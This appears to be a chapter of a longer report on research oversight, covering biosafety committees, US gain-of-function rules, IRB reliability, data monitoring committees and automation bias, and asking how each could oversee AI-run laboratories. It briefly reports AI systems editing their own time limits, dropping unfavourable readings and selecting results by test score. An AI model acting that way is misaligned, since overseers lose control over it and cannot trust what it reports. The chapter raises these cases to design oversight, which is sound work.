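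If an organisation receives NIH support for work with engineered genes, the guidelines cover all such work there, whoever pays for it, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. Committees must publish the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025, with any redactions the rules allow.

A microbiologist who wants to put a gene from the tuberculosis bacterium into a harmless one, to make a protein for a vaccine, must register the experiment with a biosafety committee and get its approval before starting. NIH (2024) requires the registration document to state where the DNA comes from, what the inserted sequence is, which organism and carrier will receive it, which protein, if any, the organism is meant to make from it, and how the laboratory will contain the work. Containment ranges from level 1, an ordinary bench, to level 4, a sealed laboratory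 for the deadliest agents. Work of this kind would usually happen at level 2.

The plan would also need NIH approval if the gene coded for a toxin that kills animals at doses below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. If the microbiologist wanted to give a microbe a new drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control, the NIH director would have to approve the plan after at least 15 days of public comment.

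These questions concern the material and its containment and have little to do with the hypothesis, so a biosafety committee can approve work without knowing what the researcher hopes to find. This is useful when the researcher is an AI system.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

The strictest US rules apply to experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread or evade vaccines. An executive order suspended federal funding for such work in May 2025. On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the government's 2024 policy on the subject.

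The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research on a biological agent meets this definition if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and could do serious damage to society. Research that only has the potential to produce such an outcome can still get funding if a new national review body finds that it does not meet the definition.

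Researchers first judge for themselves whether their project might qualify, and confirm that judgement in writing. If they think it might, they prepare a risk assessment with a review entity at their institution. The entity must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. The national body then makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days. Having the institutional reviewers help write the assessment seems like a weakness, because people are rarely good at finding flaws in a document they helped produce.

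A bigger weakness is that reviewers may never see a project if the researcher wrongly answers "no". The funding agency checks these declarations, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year. If it audited the full quarter and recognised 80 per cent of the wrong answers it examined, it would catch about 20 per cent of those the agency had missed. The penalties probably do more to keep people honest, since an institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

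Even honest researchers may struggle to apply the definition. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest of news coverage, reports that some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will add to the confusion. For example, research has "potential" if relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Two experts could agree that the likelihood is 1 per cent and still disagree about whether that is trivial.

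The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the national body and 17 November for the funding agencies' guidance. In its July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH kept projects it had already flagged on hold until it had set its own requirements.

NIH also wants to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its draft, published in August in *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026), would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as engineered organisms. It would create three levels of review: NIH and the biosafety committee together for the riskiest or least familiar work, the full committee for most of the rest, and one or a few members for low-risk work. The last option would be new, since the current guidelines don't let a committee delegate its review the way an IRB can (NIH comparison, 2026). Public comment closed on 19 October, and the policy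 would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

### Slow, inconsistent and rarely inspected

There is little good evidence on how boards perform, but some of it shows that they can treat the same proposal very differently. Green, Lowery and colleagues designed a study to qualify for expedited review, then sought approval for it at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They reported in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006) that ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, one exempted it and one rejected it as too risky.

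Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The team's staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process, or 109 hours per site. Three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly over the wording of the consent form, and only 12 per cent asked for a change of substance or procedure. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

This is one old study of one low-risk project, so it doesn't tell us how the typical board behaves now. It does show that the boards didn't all apply the same standard, since they all reviewed the same protocol. Since January 2020, most federally funded studies involving several US institutions have had to rely on a single IRB. This removes much of the duplication and saves a great deal of time, but it hides the disagreement between boards more than it resolves it. If one board in 43 would have spotted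 a real danger, the study now has a small chance of going to that board.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested ethics review with a fake study. *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a medical device company and a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens after operations. Two boards rejected the study because of safety concerns. A third approved it, and its records described the gel as "probably very safe". The application falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the gel for sale, and the board did not check.

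Three attempts, one of which won approval, are too few to estimate how often boards make such mistakes. But a sponsor needs only one board to agree. If each board had a one-in-five chance of approving a bad study, and their decisions were independent, a sponsor willing to try five boards would have a 67 per cent chance of getting approval.

The board that approved the gel was independent: it belonged to no research institution and charged fees to review other people's studies. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that independent boards' share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021, while mergers, some of them driven by private equity, reduced the number of such boards. They face pressure to be lenient because a paying customer can take its next study to another board. University boards face similar pressure because their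 own institutions want the grants.

Federal inspectors could correct for this, but they visit very few of the roughly 2,300 boards in the United States. Of the two agencies responsible, the Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. At the FDA's rate, it would take 17 years to visit every board once. The FDA later found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to visit each independent board at least once every five years. The Office for Human Research Protections told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts had slowed its own improvements.

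### Nobody knows how much harm the boards prevent

Inspections show whether a board follows the rules, but not whether the rules protect anyone. In June 2020, members of Congress asked GAO whether existing standards adequately protect people in approved trials, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*. GAO found that neither agency had ever assessed this and recommended that they examine ways to measure effectiveness. The agencies consulted experts in 2023 and 2024 but adopted no new measure. GAO closed the recommendation anyway because it judged that the discussions had met the recommendation's intent.

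The agencies have a fair excuse, because this is very hard to measure. When a board makes Priya exclude people on insulin, nobody runs the original version of her study to see whether anyone would have collapsed. Serious harm is also rare. Suppose that one study in 1,000 would seriously injure someone through bad planning, and that board review halves this rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 47,000 studies with review and 47,000 without. No one is going to run a trial that large, and leaving half the studies unreviewed would be unethical.

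GAO suggested more practical approaches, including mock protocols. Researchers could plant known dangers in made-up applications and count how many each board catches, much as Luo and colleagues planted flaws in AI-written studies. This would measure detection and consistency, but it would miss the studies that researchers improve or drop because they know a board will read them. That deterrent effect may well be the main benefit of IRBs, and there is no good estimate of its size.

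Boards are not useless, since a study like Tuskegee would have great difficulty getting approval today. But the record of IRBs is a weak argument for copying the model elsewhere, because nobody has shown how well IRBs work.

### AI on both sides of the application

Researchers already use AI to draft applications, and committees are beginning to use it to help handle them. Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) summarises an article by Mohammad Hosseini and three co-authors, who want guidelines for both uses and want people to make every final decision. They warn that AI tools can produce convincing text that is wrong or incomplete, expose confidential details, and weaken accountability if people treat the output as authoritative. Advarra sells review services and employs two of the co-authors, so it has an interest in human reviewers remaining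 necessary, but the advice is sensible.

The older evidence suggests where AI would help most. Most of the resubmissions that Green and colleagues dealt with concerned the wording of consent forms, which a language model could fix before submission. A model with access to public records could also have checked within minutes whether the FDA had cleared GAO's gel. Deciding whether 40 people with diabetes should go without food for 36 hours is a different kind of problem, because it depends on how much risk the knowledge is worth.

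AI also makes a plausible application easy to write. A board that takes good prose as a sign of careful planning will do worse than before, and it may get more applications to read, as STOC did.

Under the expedited track, a single human reviewer can approve a study but not reject it. It would be safer to let an AI reviewer send any application to the full board but never approve one. The current rules come close to this, because only the chair or an experienced board member can give expedited approval.

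### What a committee could approve in an AI-run laboratory

Before she started, Priya knew how long people would fast and what she would measure. But an AI research system connected to a laboratory may choose each experiment based on the previous result, so no one can write an accurate protocol for the whole project at the start.

This is still mostly a problem for the near future. Resnik and colleagues describe today's self-driving laboratories, where AI directs robots, as running routine experiments from protocols that people supply, with a lot of supervision. An ordinary application suits such a laboratory. They also point out that human researchers often revise a protocol after preliminary results, so committees have some experience with changing plans, though an autonomous system would change them more often.

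Even slower changes cause trouble. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a March 2024 workshop at the University of Oxford, where researchers and ethics committee members discussed how to review projects that use AI. Some feared that ethics review could not keep up, since the best AI technique for a study might change between approval and the start of work. Participants suggested faster reviews, a panel of specialists to consult, and periodic checks during projects. Some also warned against reviewing a project more strictly just because it involves AI. That seems right, since a system that can order DNA deserves more scrutiny than one that can only draw graphs, however capable the second is.

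Suppose an AI research system is trying to improve an enzyme that breaks down plastic. It picks genes, orders the DNA, has a robot insert it into a harmless bacterium and measures the result. It runs many experiments in parallel and starts a new one every hour. A biosafety committee could approve three different things.

A biosafety committee could approve the question, "Can this enzyme work faster?" Approval would take one meeting, but most of the current registration document would be blank, and the committee could not judge the risk without knowing which genes the AI system would use.

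A committee could approve each experiment. If the system waited two days for each answer, it would be idle 98 per cent of the time. If one committee member approved requests around the clock at ten minutes each, the 720 requests in a month would take 120 hours. That is most of a full-time job, and such repetitive work makes automation bias more likely. The current guidelines don't allow a single member to approve requests, though NIH's draft would for low-risk work.

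The third option is to approve a range of actions. The committee might allow work with one bacterial strain and genes from a list of 20, in cultures of up to ten litres at containment level 1, with no toxins. The system could carry out any work within those limits, and anything else would need a new decision. This fits biosafety review fairly well, because NIH's draft requires fresh approval only for changes that could affect the original safety assessment. The IRB rules are a poorer fit because they require approval for any change to a study with human subjects, although one member can approve minor changes.

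A range seems clearly the best of the three, but it's hard to write, partly because safe parts can combine into something unsafe. Twenty permitted genes give 1,140 possible sets of three, and the committee can't study them all. NIH would have committees consider whether sequences from several sources could produce a riskier organism together than any of them would separately. The committee might cap the number of new genes in any one bacterium.

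Risk assessments may also lack their usual starting point, the organism that a gene came from. Under NIH's draft, committees would initially assume that each sequence will do what it did in that organism, but an AI system can design a protein that never existed in any organism. The draft lists organisms made with the help of AI among its examples of novel organisms, and it would require approval from both NIH and the committee where no recommended containment level exists. It sets no deadline for NIH's decision, so a system that kept inventing new organisms could spend much of its time waiting for approval.

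Somebody also has to enforce the range. The limits shouldn't be in code that the system can edit, as the AI Scientist's time limit was. It would be better to build them into the equipment and the ordering account. If the purchasing software blocks orders for any gene that isn't on the list, it doesn't matter how the system interprets the committee's decision.

NIH's draft would let an approval last up to three years. That is reasonable for a person who does five experiments a week, or about 780 over the three years. An AI system that ran one experiment an hour would complete more than 26,000. An approval for an AI-run laboratory should probably expire after a set number of experiments as well as after a date. If the limit were 780, the system would need the committee's approval again after about 33 days.

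The July policy on dangerous research also requires researchers to evaluate their work continuously, halt it if it develops the potential for a dangerous outcome, and report it within 24 hours if it may fall under the ban. This is especially difficult with an unattended system. A person at the bench can notice that a microbe is behaving strangely. If a robot detects the same thing when nobody is there, either the system must recognise what it means and stop by itself, or someone must be on call. The human researcher is legally responsible either way. Some participants in the Oxford workshop similarly held that researchers accept responsibility for an AI system's unclear behaviour when they choose to use it.

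Studies of people raise a similar problem. An AI system that interviews volunteers might change its questions after each conversation and drift from sleep habits to suicidal thoughts. An IRB could approve a list of topics and require the system to hand the conversation to a person if it leaves them. The rules define interaction as contact between an investigator and a subject. A board would almost certainly treat the system as the investigator's tool, but explicit rules would be better, because a literal reader could argue that a chat with a machine doesn't count.

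### Research that no committee has to approve

Many AI-run studies would never reach these councils. The table assumes an American university that receives NIH funding.

| What the AI system does | Approval it needs first |
|---|---|
| Runs machine learning experiments on public benchmarks | None |
| Tests battery materials with a robot | None from these committees |
| Interviews volunteers online | IRB, unless the study is exempt |
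| Puts tuberculosis genes into harmless bacteria | Biosafety committee |
| Designs a new virus on a computer | Usually none |
| Directs a laboratory that builds the virus | Biosafety committee, and possibly national review or a funding ban |

Ordinary law still applies to studies that don't need a committee's approval before they start. For example, a robot that handles solvents is subject to workplace safety rules. The AI Scientist's own experiments would need no ethics approval under the US rules.

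An IRB could not fill this gap by reviewing its studies more broadly, because federal rules tell boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among a study's risks. If an AI company tested a new persuasion technique on volunteers, the board would ask whether the study might harm them, but not how the technique could affect an election. The limit is reasonable because five people at a university have no special ability to forecast such effects and could block a lot of useful research by trying. But it puts the largest worries about AI research outside the board's remit, including the dangers of automated AI development, which lie mostly in what the next model can do.

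Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the July policy exempts purely computational work, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy deliberately separates designing an agent from building one, and its rules apply once somebody proposes to make the agent. A group of government agencies will also monitor developments that involve both AI and biology. The exemption protects a great deal of harmless modelling, and a digital design cannot infect anyone by itself. However, the design can be copied, and whoever eventually builds the agent may not ask for permission.

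Most of these rules also depend on federal money. A private company that has never taken a federal grant can engineer microbes without an NIH-registered biosafety committee, although the FDA has its own rules for trials of drugs and devices. The U.S. Government acknowledges in its policy that stopping dangerous research everywhere would take further legislation. The gap matters for AI-run laboratories, which private investors can fund.

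Laboratories can also be checked when they order DNA, because a design can't do anything until it is made into a molecule. In June, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter asking Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and keep records. Screening works the same way whether the customer is a university, a start-up or an AI system, and it takes up a committee's time only when an order looks suspicious. However, screening that compares orders with known pathogens may miss a dangerous AI-designed sequence that resembles none of them.

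## Data monitoring committees: the power to stop a clinical trial

An ethics board approves a clinical trial before anyone knows whether the treatment works, and normally doesn't see how the treatment groups compare while the trial runs. Many large trials also have a data monitoring committee, or data and safety monitoring board, a small group of outside experts who compare the groups' results at planned points and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. Few other councils in research have real authority to stop work under way.

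### Why only the committee sees the results

In a typical drug trial, a computer randomly assigns each patient to the new drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who gets which. The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, doesn't know how the groups compare either. If the sponsor and the doctors learned halfway through that patients on the drug were doing slightly better, the sponsor might be tempted to change the analysis, and the doctors might stop enrolling patients who could end up on placebo.

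But someone has to watch for harm. If a 70-year-old in a heart trial has a heart attack, nobody can tell whether the drug caused it without comparing the number of heart attacks in the two groups. In 1967, outside advisers to the NIH proposed giving this job to a formal committee, because people who design and run a trial can't be expected to judge its early results objectively.

The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how a committee should work. The sponsor usually helps choose the members, who are mostly clinicians, with at least one biostatistician. Members can be paid for serving but should have no other current financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. People known to have strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. A written charter sets out the meeting schedule, the data the members will see and the recommendations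 they can make.

Each meeting usually has two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late data with the committee. The sponsor and investigators then leave, and an independent statistician shows the committee the results by treatment group. Most often the committee reports only that the trial should continue as designed, which reveals very little about the results.

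The sponsor has the final say on whether to stop the trial. However, if the committee makes a recommendation about serious side effects, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report them to the FDA.

The FDA's 2024 document is still a draft, so the agency's 2006 guidance remains in effect. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* describes the draft as neither final nor in effect, and no final version appears among the May to August 2026 entries in the FDA's *Recently Issued Guidance Documents*. The international rules, which regulators and the drug industry write together through a body called ICH, are final. According to the EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the main text has applied in the European Union since July 2025, and a second annex will follow on 15 January 2027.

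Neither set of rules generally requires a committee. Under ICH, a sponsor "may consider" having one. The FDA strongly recommends a committee when patients risk death or serious illness, but requires one only for certain emergency research without consent. The NIH is stricter about the research it funds. Its nursing institute, NINR, says that trials at several sites need a board if they pose potential risk to participants. In November the NIH proposed going further. CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy* describes a draft that would require a risk-based monitoring plan for all NIH-supported clinical research, including the almost two-thirds of the portfolio that isn't clinical trials.

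### The price of looking early

Suppose a drug does nothing. If researchers test it once, at the end of the trial, at the usual 5 per cent level, they have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it has an effect. If they test after each fifth of the data comes in, and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14 per cent. This is lower than the 23 per cent that five tests on separate data would give, because each test includes the data from the earlier ones.

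A committee needs stricter thresholds to look this often. It usually expresses the result as a z-score, the difference between the groups divided by the difference that chance alone would typically produce. A single test at the 5 per cent level requires a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction. The O'Brien–Fleming method, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, instead sets this threshold for look k of five:

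z needed = 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Share of the data | z-score needed | Chance of a result this extreme at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.85% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The chance of a false alarm over all five looks is back to 5 per cent. Because the method makes early stopping very difficult, the last test can be almost as easy to pass as it would be with no earlier looks.

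Consider a heart drug at its second look, with 1,000 patients in each group. So far 80 patients on the drug have died and 112 on placebo. The z-score is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two groups, p is the rate in both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. The rates differ by 3.2 percentage points, and chance typically produces a difference of about 1.3, so z is 2.43. A single test would count that as significant. The threshold at the second look is 3.23, however, so the trial continues.

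The decision to continue is uncomfortable because, if the drug works, some patients on placebo will die in the coming months who would have lived on the drug. But a committee that stopped at every result like this would also stop many trials of useless drugs that appeared to work, and doctors would then prescribe those drugs to far more people than the trials enrolled.

Stopping early for benefit can also exaggerate the drug's effect in the published results. With 80 deaths on the drug, the trial would cross the second threshold only if about 124 patients on placebo had died, which would put deaths on the drug 35 per cent lower. If the drug really prevents a fifth of deaths, the trial can stop at that point only if chance has made the drug look better than it is.

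Committees usually require less proof of harm than of benefit to stop a trial. They also don't have to follow the stopping thresholds mechanically. Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reports that the FDA's final guidance on trials with planned changes lets a committee depart from the expected algorithm. Committees need this flexibility because a z-score for deaths doesn't account for a new side effect or the results of another trial.

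### The heart drugs that killed patients

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them, believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) sponsored, tested that belief with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

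The investigators first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the main comparison, in which they received either the drug or a placebo. The trial therefore tested the drugs in the patients who seemed most likely to benefit.

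The investigators had planned a one-sided test for benefit at the 5 per cent level, which requires a z-score of only 1.64. At its first meeting, in March 1987, before it had seen any results, the monitoring board recommended the usual threshold of 1.96, although this lowered the trial's chance of detecting a real benefit from 90 to about 85 per cent.

The board reviewed the interim data on 11 April 1989. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a 1989 editorial, recounts that the board was surprised to find that encainide and flecainide seemed to be killing people. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos. By the formula above, the z-score is about 3.9. The trial had its own stopping rules, but that result would have crossed every O'Brien–Fleming threshold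 except the first.

The sponsor stopped both arms. The chairman of the steering committee presented the figures at a press conference on 25 April, two weeks after the review. Pink Sheet's *BRISTOL-MYERS' ENKAID, RIKER's TAMBOCOR WILL BE INDICATED ONLY FOR LIFE-THREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS* reported that the drugs' labels would no longer cover milder cases. In the final analysis, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

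No doctor could have noticed this in the clinic. A cardiologist with ten such patients on the drugs would expect fewer than one death or cardiac arrest in ten months. If one occurred, the cardiologist would have no reason to blame the drug, because the patient already had a bad heart and the drug had visibly steadied its rhythm.

The trial continued with moricizine, now in patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems. According to NHLBI's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, that part also stopped early because of extra deaths and cardiac arrests. In 1989 the board had strong evidence against only two of the three drugs, though with hindsight it could have stopped all three then.

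DeMets, Furberg and Friedman present this trial as one of nine in which a treatment turned out to be harmful. Eight of the nine stopped earlier than planned. This shows that committees have used their power many times, but it isn't a success rate, because the cases were picked for teaching.

### A dispute over a vaccine

The second episode concerns a sponsor's public statements. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 per cent effective against symptomatic illness in a trial with more than 32,000 volunteers, most of them in the United States. The figure came from an interim analysis of 141 cases.

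The trial's monitoring board had seen more recent data. It wrote to the company and to the US agencies that supported the trial. Soon after midnight one of them, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said publicly that the board was concerned AstraZeneca might have used outdated information and so given an incomplete picture. In its letter, which The Washington Post obtained, the board put the vaccine's efficacy at between 69 and 74 per cent on the newer data and accused the company of releasing the most favourable figures instead of the most complete ones.

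AstraZeneca replied that it had planned the interim analysis in advance, with a cut-off date of 17 February. On 25 March it published a fuller analysis of 190 cases, which put efficacy at 76 per cent. Two volunteers had received the vaccine for every one on placebo, so these figures imply an efficacy of only about 65 per cent for the 49 additional cases. That would explain why the board, which had been following the newer cases, objected to the figure of 79 per cent.

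The company had a reasonable defence, since a cut-off date set in advance prevents a sponsor from waiting until the results look best. But such a date doesn't oblige anyone to announce the older result when a newer one is nearly ready. The difference between the two figures was small, and the vaccine clearly worked by either one, so it's debatable whether the matter deserved a public dispute during a pandemic.

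The board had no power to correct the announcement, but it succeeded because it could write to a government agency that had no vaccine sales to protect and was willing to publish the complaint. A board that reports only to a private company, under a confidentiality agreement, could do little more than protest in private or resign. METR was in a somewhat better position at Anthropic, since it could publish its conclusions.

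### How committees fail

A committee can weigh a drug's benefits against its risks only if it receives data on both. Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* points out that sponsors often supply data on benefits only if the committee asks. By asking, the committee reveals to the sponsor that it is worried about safety. Cytel sells statistical services for trials, but the problem is real. The FDA's draft guidance offers a simple solution, recommending that sponsors plan to provide enough data for the committee to assess both benefits and risks.

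Even complete data can be hard to interpret. Around the end of 1999, the board for a trial of the painkiller Vioxx saw roughly twice as many serious heart problems and deaths among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older drug. Without a placebo group, the board couldn't be sure whether Vioxx was damaging hearts or naproxen was protecting them, and it let the trial finish. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial with a placebo group confirmed the danger. Eight of the nine trials in DeMets and colleagues' collection had a placebo group, which is consistent with the idea that such a group makes signs of harm easier to interpret.

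Sponsors can also end a trial whatever the committee thinks. The company behind CONVINCE, a blood pressure drug trial with more than 16,000 patients, closed it two years early for business reasons. A committee's authority is strongest when it recommends stopping for safety, because a sponsor that ignored the advice would have to explain itself to regulators, and perhaps to a court. The committee has much less influence over a sponsor that wants to stop.

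There is also a shortage of people to serve. *Data Safety Monitoring Boards and the Case for Publishing Negative Results* (Inker, 2026) discusses how few formal ways there are to learn the work, while sponsors often look for members who have done it before. If the same few experts keep being invited, they have some reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

It's hard to say how common these failures are. Committees meet in private and keep their records confidential during the trial, so outsiders mostly hear about dramatic stops or public disputes.

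### Triggers fixed in advance

A committee that decides which results are alarming only after seeing the data can rationalize continuing the trial or overreact to a chance fluctuation. Writing down the criteria beforehand reduces both risks, and meeting them doesn't have to stop the trial automatically.

*Effect of intermediate care on mortality following emergency abdominal surgery*, a 2013 protocol, describes a two-step rule for stopping a Danish trial of closer nursing after surgery. The committee would first compare deaths after results from 200 patients or 75 deaths. If chance would produce such a large difference less than once in 1,000 trials, the committee would look again after 100 more patients or 25 more deaths. It could advise stopping only if the second result was equally strong. This rule makes a false alarm very unlikely, but if the treatment is harmful, more patients receive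 it while the committee waits for confirmation.

A Swedish trial that aims to cut unnecessary tests in intensive care has no formal monitoring committee because the investigators consider the risk minimal. Instead, according to *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, a protocol from September 2026, two senior intensive care doctors from outside the trial team read monthly reports on deaths. If mortality in a unit passes a preset level, they must review it, and they can recommend suspending the intervention in that unit alone.

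The ICH guideline applies the same idea to how a trial is run. Where relevant, sponsors should set acceptable ranges beforehand and check for a systematic problem if the trial goes outside one.

An AI research system could have similar triggers. Marta's rust-testing system dropped the four worst readings for its leading coating as sensor faults. Sensors do fail, so one dropped reading is weak evidence of a problem, like one heart attack in a trial of older people. It is more suspicious that the system dropped more readings for the leading coating than for the others, and that all of them counted against that coating. Software could check for this pattern after every batch and pause the system until Marta had reviewed the dropped readings.

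The trigger should probably pause the work automatically and let a person decide whether to restart it. Pausing a drug trial is a serious step because patients may lose a treatment that helps them. Pausing a program usually only delays the work, though in a laboratory cell cultures might die. The threshold for a pause can be low where pausing would do little harm.

### Keeping results from the system

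The two AI scientist systems in the PNAS audit chose among their experiments by looking at test scores. A drug company can't easily do the equivalent during a trial because it doesn't have the results by treatment group. An outside group could similarly keep test scores from an AI system during its research by holding the test data on its own computers and scoring the system's final method once.

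The group would have to limit what it revealed before the final judgement. If the system could learn the score of every method it submitted, it could still pick the one that scored best by chance. A monitoring committee limits what it reveals by reporting only that the trial should continue. A group monitoring an AI system could do the same, at least for the data it intends to use for the final judgement.

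The group should also receive the whole execution record by default. If it had to request a particular log, the developer would learn where the group suspected a fault, which is the problem Cytel describes. The system would learn this too if it could read the request.

Separation from the people who gain by continuing matters at least as much. A company racing to release a model has strong reasons to see an ambiguous warning as noise, as does a drug's sponsor. The FDA acknowledges that a very strict definition of independence can exclude the people who know most. This would be a serious problem in AI, where many of the best-qualified experts work for the leading companies, own their shares or use their models in research. The FDA's compromise is to let knowledgeable insiders speak at the open session but keep them out of the closed one. AI companies could adopt this with little change.

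### Thousands of experiments without a death count

A monitoring committee usually follows one trial, meets a few times and compares results on an outcome agreed on beforehand. An AI research system could run thousands of experiments between two meetings. The FDA doubts that committees are practical for trials that finish quickly. It suggests that these trials pause before each dose increase or rely on an independent monitor who can act faster. An AI system could likewise pause before any step that increases the risk, such as using a new organism or connecting to the internet.

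Running many experiments also makes the false alarm problem much worse. Suppose software tests each of 720 experiments in a month for a fault, at the usual 5 per cent level. Even if nothing is wrong, it will raise about 36 alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm that month to 5 per cent, it would have to raise an alarm only when a test's z-score reached about 4.

A fault with an average z-score of 3 would trigger the ordinary test 85 per cent of the time but the stricter one only 16 per cent. A council therefore has to choose between checking dozens of false alarms and missing most faults of this size. It can do somewhat better by combining results across experiments, because weak signs of the same fault in 50 experiments add up to strong evidence.

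It's harder still to decide what to count. The heart trial could count deaths, but an open-ended research project has no equivalent measure, and the measures it does have can mislead. Encainide and flecainide reduced extra heartbeats as doctors had hoped, so they would have looked successful in a trial that measured only those beats. AI research systems often work towards a benchmark score, which may be just as loosely related to what people want. A committee that monitored only that score could see it improve while the research got worse.

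Some questions about AI research have a clear outcome and a fair comparison. Before a company lets a new model run its research, it could randomly divide a set of tasks between the old model and the new one, and have outsiders count how often each broke a restriction or misreported a result. A monitoring committee would know how to act on those figures. It would be much less useful for judging whether the research was heading in a good direction, because the project has no comparison group.

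## Clinicians who check AI: missed errors and lost skill

A monitoring committee can act only on problems that somebody notices. The best evidence on how well people notice a machine's errors comes from medicine, where doctors already work with diagnostic software and researchers can often establish whether the doctor or the software was right.

Automation bias takes two forms. A person may accept a machine's wrong answer, or may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

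### Wrong advice about eardrums

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 Swedish family doctors, trainees and medical students on 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or had an acute infection, which may call for antibiotics. Participants had 30 seconds per picture and first diagnosed the whole set unaided. They then saw the same pictures in a new order, with a probability for each diagnosis that appeared to come from an AI system. A researcher had made up the probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 pictures and a wrong one for three.

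The advice raised overall accuracy from 64 to 75 per cent, but on the three pictures where the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 41 to 25 per cent.

| Clinical experience | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

Working alone, participants had given 322 correct answers on those three pictures. After seeing the wrong advice, they abandoned 174 of those answers, just over half. Their average confidence on these pictures was 3.2 out of 6 both before and after the advice, so it did not reflect the drop in accuracy.

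The most experienced doctors' accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, the most of any group, although Hedman and colleagues write that the wrong advice did not mislead these doctors. With 34 doctors and three pictures, that figure is imprecise. The three pictures were also harder than the rest from the start. Some doctors would have changed their answers on a second look even without AI, and the experiment had no comparison group to measure this. But accuracy on the other 18 pictures rose from 67 to 83 per cent, so a second look alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

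A participant who copied the AI every time would have scored 86 per cent, compared with the 75 per cent that participants achieved with its help. Copying is therefore a sensible way to get more diagnoses right, but a person who always copies cannot do an overseer's job, which is to catch the one answer in seven that is wrong.

### Experience and training

A 2023 experiment had already shown a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Sánchez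 cautions that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than this, and that nobody's health depended on the readings.

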